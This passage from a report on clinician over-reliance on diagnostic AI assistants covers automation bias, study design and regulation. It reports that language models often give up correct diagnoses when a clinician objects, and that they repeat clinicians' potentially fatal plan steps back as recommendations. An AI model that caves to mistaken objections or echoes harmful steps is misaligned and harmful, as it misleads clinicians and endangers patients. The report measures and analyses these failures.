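The comparison overstates the gap because an answer failed if it omitted even one correct diagnosis or included even one incorrect one, a standard that is harder to meet with a list than with a single diagnosis. In a statistical model of accuracy on each question, accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher for final diagnoses than for lists of possible diagnoses.

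Rao and colleagues show that success on final diagnoses is a poor guide to how well an assistant handles the start of a case. They also conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but the scores do not establish this, because a model could also fail by listing too many diagnoses. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, and turning them on might have improved the lists.

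If an assistant narrows too early, a clinician may defer before she has seen the alternatives. Suppose its first answer about the man with chest pain is only "pulmonary embolism". Her next questions and its replies are likely to be about embolism, which might make the diagnosis seem better supported without adding any evidence for it. Everett and colleagues designed their assistant to broaden physicians' thinking. It was meant to give five diagnoses and seven next steps, although the physicians had to submit only three of each.

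An assistant can also ask for missing facts before it answers. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that Maximin Lange and colleagues developed to make models do this. With BODHI, one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another's rose from zero to about 74%. The developers have tested it only on written cases, and these rates don't measure whether such questions make clinicians defer more appropriately.

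### The challenge

An assistant should change a disputed answer only if the clinician's objection is correct. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a physician pointed out that the assistant had wrongly described a patient as having a fever. The patient's temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. The assistant replied that the physician was "absolutely correct" and withdrew the claim. That correction was justified, but a model can reply the same way to a mistaken objection.

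Lopez and colleagues measured how often models switch in each situation. When a model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, the simulated clinician argued for the right one. When it had chosen the right one, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The first two columns of results below come from the study. The last two are calculations for a clinician who thinks her diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right and the assistant's a 40% chance:

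| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Her belief if it switches | Her belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 74% | 27% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 6% | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% | 73% | 59% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time it was challenged, so a change should barely affect the clinician's belief. If it kept its answer, that would be strong evidence against hers, but this rarely happened. GPT-5 with high reasoning seldom changed its answer, so a change was informative. But it also kept most of its wrong answers, so a clinician who took its persistence as proof that it was right would often defer to a mistake.

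These calculations assume that either she or the assistant is right, and that the simulated arguments resemble a real clinician's. Even so, they show why she should give the same reply more weight from some models than from others. A designer could measure both switching rates before release and tell users how the assistant tends to respond to objections.

Giving reasons does not affect every model in the same way. When the simulated clinician proposed a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 (with no reasoning) abandoned a correct one 17% of the time if the clinician gave no reasons and 46% of the time if the clinician gave them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 74% without reasons and 43% with them. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement but examine an argument more critically, though they did not test this.

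#### How sure the clinician sounds

Models also seem to follow a physician's opinion more readily when it is assertive. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models medical exam questions that included a false opinion from other physicians. These physicians had either "ruled out" the correct answer (assertive) or thought it "might not be" the answer (hedged).

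Assertive wording led to more errors, and it mattered more than how experienced the physicians giving the opinion were. GPT-4o was the most susceptible. The small models based on Llama 3 changed little and sometimes did better with the false opinion, apparently because their reasoning was erratic.

Two problems weaken Lim and colleagues' evidence. One published prompt told the model to choose its answer "accordingly", so some errors may reflect obedience to that instruction rather than deference to a physician. The list of prompts also labels a version containing "ruled out" as hedged, which contradicts the method they describe. Because they put the opinion in the opening question, their results may not apply to an objection raised later in a conversation.

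Lopez and colleagues provide better evidence that a clinician's hedges can help. When a clinician's misleading analysis was included, the share of GPT-5's lists that contained the right diagnosis fell from 76% to 65%. Adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" eliminated that drop. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 71% without a clinician's analysis, 67% with a misleading one and 73% when the statement was added to the misleading one.

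The hedging statement did not reduce the benefit of a correct analysis. Software could therefore add one to every message that contains a clinician's opinion, so that she would not have to judge when her own reasoning was weak. Hedging every opinion would be an imprecise signal to a human reader, but it seems to work on these models.

### The revised answer

Both the assistant and the physician may revise their answers in response to a challenge or an exchange of opinions. Everett and colleagues recorded the physicians' revisions. Among physicians who wrote their own answers first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model, fell in 12, and stayed the same in most of the rest. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

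Revisions made good answers worse in 12 cases (about 8%). How much of this was over-reliance is unclear from the scores, because the researchers did not report whether the model's advice was wrong in those cases. A physician might also have misunderstood good advice.

At the end of their sessions, 96% of physicians in one group and 97% in the other agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. The survey did not cover individual cases, so their confidence may not have risen in cases where their list got worse. Still, because nearly all the physicians felt more confident, that feeling is a poor sign that a particular revision was right.

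When the assistant revises its plan, it can also repeat a clinician's mistake back to her as a recommendation. Suppose she mentions that she plans to send the man home with antibiotics, and the assistant's revised plan includes the same step. She may take this as a second opinion, when the assistant has only repeated her idea.

Lopez and colleagues tested language models with plans that contained harmful steps. Clinicians had graded each step by how much harm it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

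Many of these repetitions were inconsistent. Across all 21 versions, models repeated an average of 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. An assistant that kept only the steps found in most runs would therefore omit most of the dangerous ones and keep about 73% of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested.

The filter requires 20 runs for each answer and is less effective for models that consistently repeat steps. GPT-4o repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs. Statements of uncertainty did not solve this problem either. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run without an added prompt, and between 37% and 52% with the prompts that Lopez and colleagues tried.

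### The summary

By the end of a long exchange, the clinician may remember the conclusion better than how she reached it. A summary could remind her which opinions were independent and what remained uncertain, or it could leave that information out.

The invented example shows what is at stake. The clinician starts with a 60% belief in pneumonia and mentions it in her question, and the assistant agrees. She then asks whether it could be an embolism instead. Suppose that, having agreed with her, the assistant keeps its answer of pneumonia 80% of the time if that is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. Her belief should change as follows:

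| Step | What she reads | Justified belief in pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | Nothing from the assistant | 60% |
| First answer | Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis | 69% |
| Challenge | Pneumonia still fits better than an embolism | 78% |
| Summary | "Both analyses favour pneumonia" | 78% |

The summary should not raise her belief, because it contains no new evidence. But if she mistook the first answer for an independent opinion, her belief would have risen from 60% to 94%, and then to 96% after the challenge. She would then think there was a 4% chance that the man had something other than pneumonia, when the chance was really 22%, and so she might not order a scan for a clot.

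Everett and colleagues' assistant produced a joint analysis that labelled each diagnosis as coming from the physician, the model or both. This is a sensible way to expose disagreement, but when the model has already been given the physician's answers, "both" may mean only that it copied them.

The assistant also left out the joint analysis in 10% of the cases in which the physician had answered first. The researchers did not test how leaving it out affected physicians' decisions. To keep disagreements visible, a designer could have ordinary software build the table from the two saved answers instead of relying on the model to produce it.

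*Possible or Definite?* found that rewriting can also change how certain a diagnosis sounds. If the assistant's first answer was "probably pneumonia" and the summary has only "pneumonia", the diagnosis sounds more certain without any new finding. The software could store the original wording, with the date and any pending tests, and copy it into the summary unchanged.

### The note

People who never saw the conversation learn the diagnosis from the note in the patient's record. If the note contains only "pneumonia", the next clinician cannot tell that an embolism was still possible. Clinicians can correct this when they edit an AI-drafted note, and Zhou and colleagues examined how often clinicians change the hedges in these notes.

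Clinicians left the hedging unchanged in about 90% of the note sections. When they did change it, they tended to make the wording more cautious, with 3,440 sections becoming less certain and 2,516 more certain.

The method is biased towards finding less certainty. The researchers' word list has 386 terms that signal uncertainty, including ordinary words such as "or" and "if", but only 46 that signal certainty, so any words clinicians add are more likely to count as uncertain than certain.

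Most of the new hedges were outside the reworded passages. Clinicians deleted about 216,000 sentences and inserted about 166,000, which contained 77,981 hedging terms. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the hedges in the inserted and deleted sentences, so the overall effect of editing on certainty is unknown.

Among the specialties listed, dermatologists' edits shifted furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists' and urologists' edits shifted towards certainty. One default level of hedging may therefore not suit every clinic.

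The software in this study did not offer its own diagnoses. The clinicians knew what had happened in the room, so they could more easily spot wording that was too strong. They might be less likely to correct an overconfident diagnosis if the software had produced it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a draft should show whether a diagnosis is confirmed or still being considered, and whether test results support it. For the man with chest pain, the draft could be "Pneumonia is suspected, but pulmonary embolism has not been excluded and no scan has been done yet."

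The note should also record that the assistant contributed to the diagnosis. Otherwise, if the assistant reads the record at the patient's next visit, it may treat its own earlier suggestion as a clinician's opinion and agree with it. The clinician would then see two seemingly independent opinions in favour of pneumonia, both partly from the same model.

### After many consultations

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 223 physicians to test whether clinicians defer less to an aid once they see it fail. The aid was a fixed display that labelled patients as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug.

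Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a rare disease, 30 with each label. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were no help in deciding whom to treat, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on either group in the second. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

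| Result | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
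| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity" and believed that it worked better for those patients. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug had a substantial effect.

Physicians still had some trust in the labels after seeing evidence against them. After seeing all 60 outcomes in the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues asked for this rating only once, so they could not measure whether trust had fallen. Physicians who rated the system as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely. Asking clinicians whether they trust an aid may therefore be a poor way to measure how much they defer to it.

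The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the error in the first experiment. Given the treatment rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. This difference arose only because more patients in the first group received the drug, but it seemed to support the labels. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

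In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. To see that the drug was useless, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But the average physician left only six or seven of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she had little evidence of how they would do without the drug.

It was reasonable enough for the physicians to keep some trust in the labels. Nobody told them how the system worked or that it might be wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would differ by at least 10 percentage points about half the time by chance alone.

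Clinicians in practice know much more about their patients than these physicians did, which could help them notice when an aid is wrong. But they may learn the outcome weeks later or never, and they rarely find out what would have happened if they had ignored the advice. A hospital could compare the aid's advice with outcomes for them, for example by reporting how many of the aid's last 100 high-confidence diagnoses of pulmonary embolism scans confirmed, and how many patients turned out to have an embolism after the aid had suggested something else.

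## Deciding which findings apply to a conversational assistant, and testing the rest

Much of the evidence on displayed confidence comes from studies that tested classifiers or recruited laypeople or students, but designers of conversational assistants need to know how clinicians will respond in a chat. Some findings probably apply there too, while others depend on features of an experiment that a real assistant would not have.

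### Comparing an experiment with the assistant

Six questions help determine whether a finding applies to a conversational assistant. Were the users clinicians? Did they ask for the advice, or did it appear automatically? Was the advice a label or prose? Did the exchange last one turn or several? How often was the aid wrong? Did the displayed confidence come from the aid, or did the researchers make it up?

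When an assistant hedges, a layperson may search online, while a clinician may return to her own diagnosis. The effect of advice also depends on experience. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Results from trainees may therefore overstate the harm to specialists, although wrong suggestions reduce specialists' accuracy too.

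A fixed display shows its advice to everyone, but a clinician chooses whether to open a chat. About 70% of the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* consulted ChatGPT. If a display stopped 15 in every 100 readers from adopting a wrong answer, but only 70% of clinicians read the advice, it would protect 10 or 11 in every 100 clinicians. Clinicians who ask for advice are also likely to be less certain, so they would have weaker grounds for rejecting a wrong answer.

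Prose also signals confidence, so a score of 60% may have less effect beside three confidently worded paragraphs than beside a bare label. Sánchez describes a concern that fluent language conveys more confidence than a model's output warrants, but found no study that had tested this directly.

When a consultation lasts several turns, the clinician can question the advice and learn more about the patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on written cases that revealed information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43%, compared with 36% for those with conventional resources alone, and an exploratory analysis found little difference in potential harm. The trial is good evidence that an assistant can help as a case unfolds. However, the graders gave credit for good decisions without deducting any for bad ones, so the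 trial cannot show how often physicians followed GPT-4's errors.

When a decision aid is often wrong, any display that makes people defer to it less has an advantage. Half the recommendations in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* were wrong, so its result may not hold for an assistant that is usually right.

Experiments that display invented confidence can show whether people react to a signal, but not whether a real signal would help them. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, which made them uninformative by design, while Jabbour and colleagues tested a better filter than most designers could build.

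### Which findings carry over

The table grades the main findings by how well they apply to a conversational assistant for clinicians. "Shown" means that clinicians used advice from a language model, even if they could not converse with it freely.

| Finding | Participants and aid | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the advice lowered diagnostic scores | Planted-error trial: 44 physicians, GPT-4o | Shown | Physicians chose whether to consult the advice. Without their first answers, the amount of over-reliance is unknown. |
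| An accuracy figure and traffic light raised scores by 7.6 points | Traffic-light trial: 72 physicians, ChatGPT-5.1 | Shown | The advice was fixed text, and half of it was wrong. |
| Physicians often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one | Chanda and colleagues: 46 physicians, CORA | Shown | This is an association, because the researchers did not assign the citations at random. |
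| An assistant that saw the physician's diagnoses often repeated them | Everett and colleagues: 70 physicians, GPT-4 | Shown | The exchange was real, but later models differ widely in how much they copy. |
| High scores increased over-reliance, and low scores reduced agreement | Rezaeian and colleagues: 28 healthcare professionals, fixed display | Plausible but untested | Clinicians reacted to numbers, but the prose around a number may outweigh it. |
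| "I'm not sure" reduced agreement and raised accuracy | Kim and colleagues: 404 laypeople, language-model answers | Plausible but untested | Clinicians may react less, and accuracy might not rise with an aid that is usually right. |
| Marking uncertain words increased agreement with right and wrong answers | Villavicencio and colleagues: 192 laypeople, GPT-4o-mini | Plausible but untested | Clinicians can recognise some doubtful claims without help from the marks. |
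| Explanations drew people towards right and wrong advice | Khanna and colleagues: 257 medical students, GPT-4o | Plausible but untested | Clinicians know more, but the strongest students were not protected. |
| Instructions biased decisions, while descriptions did not | Clinicians and non-experts deciding whether to call the police | Plausible but untested | Assistants can easily generate instructions, but this decision was not a diagnosis. |
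| Withholding wrong predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy | Jabbour and colleagues: 259 clinicians, fixed display | Unlikely to carry over at that size | A real threshold would miss more errors, and a clinician can ask a chat again. |
| Dermatologists accepted only 10% of possible corrections | Küper and colleagues: 223 dermatologists, slider | Unlikely to carry over | The figure depends on how the researchers scored the slider, and the aid gave no reasons. |
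| Wrong advice barely changed accuracy | Xu and colleagues: 153 primary care physicians, classifier | Unlikely to carry over | These physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so they had little accuracy to lose. |
| Overrides fell from 88% to 33% | Yu and colleagues: no clinicians | Unlikely to carry over | A formula produced the overrides. |

None of these experiments varied only how confident an assistant's wording was and measured what clinicians decided in a live conversation. Hedges are a good first thing to test because designers can easily change them.

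### Finding out how a product expresses confidence

A hospital that buys an assistant also gets the confidence signals its maker chose, and may be unable to change them. The product's documentation is the place to start. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that makers describe their methods, data and validation results in plain language. The description should cover patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The guidance also recommends that the output alert clinicians to missing or unexpected data.

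The FDA's recommendations do not include a confidence score, so buyers should ask the maker where any score comes from, which cases the maker tested it on, and whether the wording of an answer changes with the score.

The hospital could then run the assistant on 200 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, and run it again after removing a decisive finding, such as a scan result, from each case. If the assistant gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence both times, its tone is not a useful guide to how much evidence it has. Staff should record hedges, instructions and citations as well as scores.

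If the assistant is wrong on 10% of cases, a set of 200 will contain about 20 wrong answers. That may be enough to notice that wrong answers sound as sure as right ones, but that is far too few to measure calibration in each specialty. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the maker changes the model.

### Holding the answer fixed and varying the confidence

To test whether hedging uncertain claims improves clinicians' decisions, designers must give every version of an answer the same diagnosis, reasons and recommended tests.

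The experiment also needs plenty of wrong answers, so researchers show wrong advice more often than the assistant would normally give it. The assistant's own mistakes are the best ones to use, because invented ones may be easier to notice. If it is wrong on 10% of cases, it will make about 12 mistakes on 120 past cases, each with the confidence the assistant actually gave.

The researchers then randomly assign each clinician to one of three versions:

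- **No signal.** The answer contains no added hedge or score.
- **Real signal.** Hedges or scores follow the assistant's tested confidence.
- **Shuffled signal.** The same hedges or scores appear on randomly chosen answers.

If the shuffled signals help as much as the real ones, the designers can save themselves the work of estimating confidence for each answer.

For every case, the clinician follows the same steps:

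1. She reads the case and records her diagnosis, how likely she thinks it is and what she would do next. The software keeps this out of the chat so that the assistant cannot repeat her diagnosis back to her.
2. She chooses whether to open the assistant's answer.
3. She records her final diagnosis, its probability and her next steps. The next steps matter because wrong advice can change a treatment without changing the diagnosis, as it did in the heart-tracing trial.

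The researchers should report relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) separately for each version, including for clinicians who never opened the advice. They should also break both measures down by displayed confidence.

Recording a first answer may itself make clinicians defer less. To find out how much, the researchers could show a smaller group the advice immediately and compare that group's final accuracy with the others'.

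#### Adding the rest of the consultation

A fixed answer isolates the effect of displayed confidence but leaves out challenges, revisions and summaries, so a second experiment should use whole consultations. The researchers can fix the case, the model and the first answer, and apply the assigned style of confidence to every later reply. The content of those replies will still vary because clinicians will ask different questions. A hedge may work by prompting a better question, and the researchers should count any resulting improvement as part of the hedge's effect.

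In this experiment, researchers could reveal each case in stages, as in the GPT-4 trial, and ask clinicians for a diagnosis and a probability at each stage. The answers would show when a clinician's belief changed. Frequent questions might make clinicians more careful than usual, so half of them could answer only at the beginning and the end.

### How many decisions the test needs

A decision can reveal over-reliance, and so is eligible, only if the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 eligible decisions, or 35%. Suppose designers hope that a new display will reduce that rate to 20%, raising RSR from 65% to 80%.

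The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of eligible decisions needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 35% and 20%:

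n = (1.96 × 0.631 + 0.84 × 0.622)² ÷ 0.15² = 138

This assumes that decisions are independent, but a clinician who accepts one wrong answer may be more likely to accept another. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). To allow for this similarity, researchers multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the number of eligible decisions per clinician. With six decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. Each group then needs 207 eligible decisions, from about 35 clinicians.

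Six eligible decisions require many more than six cases. The table assumes that clinicians' first answers are right half the time, that the advice is wrong half the time, and that each consultation takes 13 minutes, the average for physicians with GPT-4 in the staged trial:

| Eligible decisions per clinician | Eligible decisions per group | Clinicians per group | Consultations per clinician | Hours per clinician |
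|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 152 | 76 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 166 | 56 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 207 | 35 | 24 | 5.3 |

Six eligible decisions per clinician is reasonable for fixed answers, which take less time, but too many for whole consultations. Physicians in the GPT-4 trial had an hour for five cases and completed only 375 of 460. Aiming for two eligible decisions per clinician means recruiting more clinicians but takes less of their time overall, about 135 hours per group instead of 187.

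Recruiting more clinicians also makes the result less dependent on a few individuals. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with only 20 radiology residents, found a strong protective effect of training level (odds ratio 0.09), but the researchers caution that the effect needs to be confirmed in larger groups.

The traffic-light trial would have been too small for this purpose even if the researchers had recorded first answers. Each group had about 36 physicians, and each physician received three wrong recommendations, so there were at most 108 decisions with wrong advice per group. If physicians' first answers had been right half the time, about 54 of these decisions would have been eligible.

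Without planted errors, the study would need an impractical number of cases. If only 5% of ordinary cases are eligible, 138 eligible decisions require about 2,760 cases per group, before any allowance for clinicians who each see several cases. At 13 minutes each, those consultations would take about 600 hours.

#### Checking that good advice still gets through

A display that cuts over-reliance may also make clinicians reject good advice, and ruling that out takes a larger experiment. Suppose RAIR is 65% and the new display does not change it. For an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 15 points, the experiment needs about 160 decisions per group in which the clinician was first wrong and the aid was right. Ruling out a fall of 10 points takes about 360 per group. Again, neither figure accounts for similarity between decisions by the same clinician.

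Even a smaller fall in RAIR could matter. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary cases, the clinician's initial answer is right and the aid's is wrong in 50, while the clinician's is wrong and the aid's is right in 200. Reducing the adoption of wrong advice from 35% to 20% would prevent 7.5 mistakes, but a fall in RAIR of just under four percentage points would cause as many.

An experiment of realistic size could easily miss a fall of four points, so the designers have to consider how each mistake would affect patients. If following wrong advice is much more dangerous than missing a correction, they might accept the display despite this uncertainty. But if the two are equally harmful, a large improvement in RSR alone is not enough to justify the display.

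### How planted errors distort vigilance

An experiment with many planted errors may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work, and so underestimate how often they would follow a wrong answer in practice. Dratsch and colleagues first gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Starting with correct answers makes early trust more realistic, but the effect may fade as the errors accumulate.

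Researchers can measure some of this distortion by comparing the first planted error each clinician meets with later ones. If clinicians adopt 40% of the first errors but 20% of the last, the average will understate the danger in practice. Researchers should randomise the order of the cases so that they don't confuse this change with differences between cases. They could also plant errors in a third of the cases for some clinicians and in a tenth for others.

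Planting errors also makes the confidence scores miscalibrated. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. It labels 600 of the 1,000 "95%", and 30 of those are wrong, so the label is accurate. If researchers then draw equal numbers of right and wrong answers at random, about 32% of the selected answers labelled "95%" will be wrong. Clinicians who notice may learn to distrust a score that is accurate in practice.

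The researchers should leave the label as it is, because the study is meant to test what clinicians would see at work. They can withhold feedback on which answers were right until the session ends, which makes it harder for clinicians to learn the study's artificial error rate. They can also weight the results to match the mix of right and wrong answers in ordinary use. This corrects the totals, but it cannot undo any suspicion that the planted errors caused.

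### What to monitor after release

Monitoring has to cover the advice that clinicians accept, especially advice given with high confidence. A hospital can draw a random sample of high-confidence answers each month and have specialists compare them with the patients' eventual diagnoses. If 90% of the sampled answers are right, the margin of error is about six percentage points for a sample of 100 and about three for a sample of 400.

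The hospital should also track how clinicians respond to low-confidence answers. If they order the suggested test for 60% of uncertain answers in the first month and 30% a year later, they may have stopped noticing the warnings, or they may have learned that the warnings are usually unnecessary. The hospital therefore needs to check how often the uncertain answers were wrong.

To estimate RAIR and RSR in practice, the software could ask for the clinician's own diagnosis first in a small random share of consultations. If 5% of cases are eligible, 1,000 such consultations would provide about 50 eligible decisions. Deliberately introducing errors into real patients' care would be unsafe, so any further tests with wrong advice should use simulated cases outside the patient record.

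Comparing clinicians' notes is easier but less sensitive. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier distinguished the two sets of notes barely better than chance, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

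That conclusion is too strong, because adopting the chatbot's suggestions would hardly change the notes if it usually suggested what physicians would have written anyway. A few copied errors could also go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary sentences. A hospital could use this method to notice a large change in practice, but it would still need to review individual decisions to find over-reliance.

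### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias in its human oversight rules, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*, as of 27 July 2026). Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

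According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The consultancy EY gives medical devices as an example of the second category.

Skitka's flight-simulator experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias. A maker that runs the kind of experiment described above would have better evidence that oversight is effective than one that only adds a warning.

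In the United States, FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. This nonbinding guidance explains when FDA considers decision support for health professionals to fall outside regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

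FDA's definition of automation bias includes errors of both commission and omission. FDA considers the bias stronger when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to weigh other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not meet the condition. An assistant intended for emergencies such as the man's chest pain would probably count as a device, even if it explained its confidence clearly.

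FDA gives little evidence for the effect of urgency. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January version, criticises FDA for citing only one paper, from 2004. The current version still cites only that paper. Rosbach and colleagues' results partly support FDA, since their pathology experts relied more on the AI system when short of time.

Wording can also affect an assistant's regulatory status. FDA's guidance distinguishes recommendations that inform a clinician's judgement from outputs intended to replace or direct it. "Start blood thinners" is closer to a directive than a list of possible diagnoses with a test to tell them apart. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.
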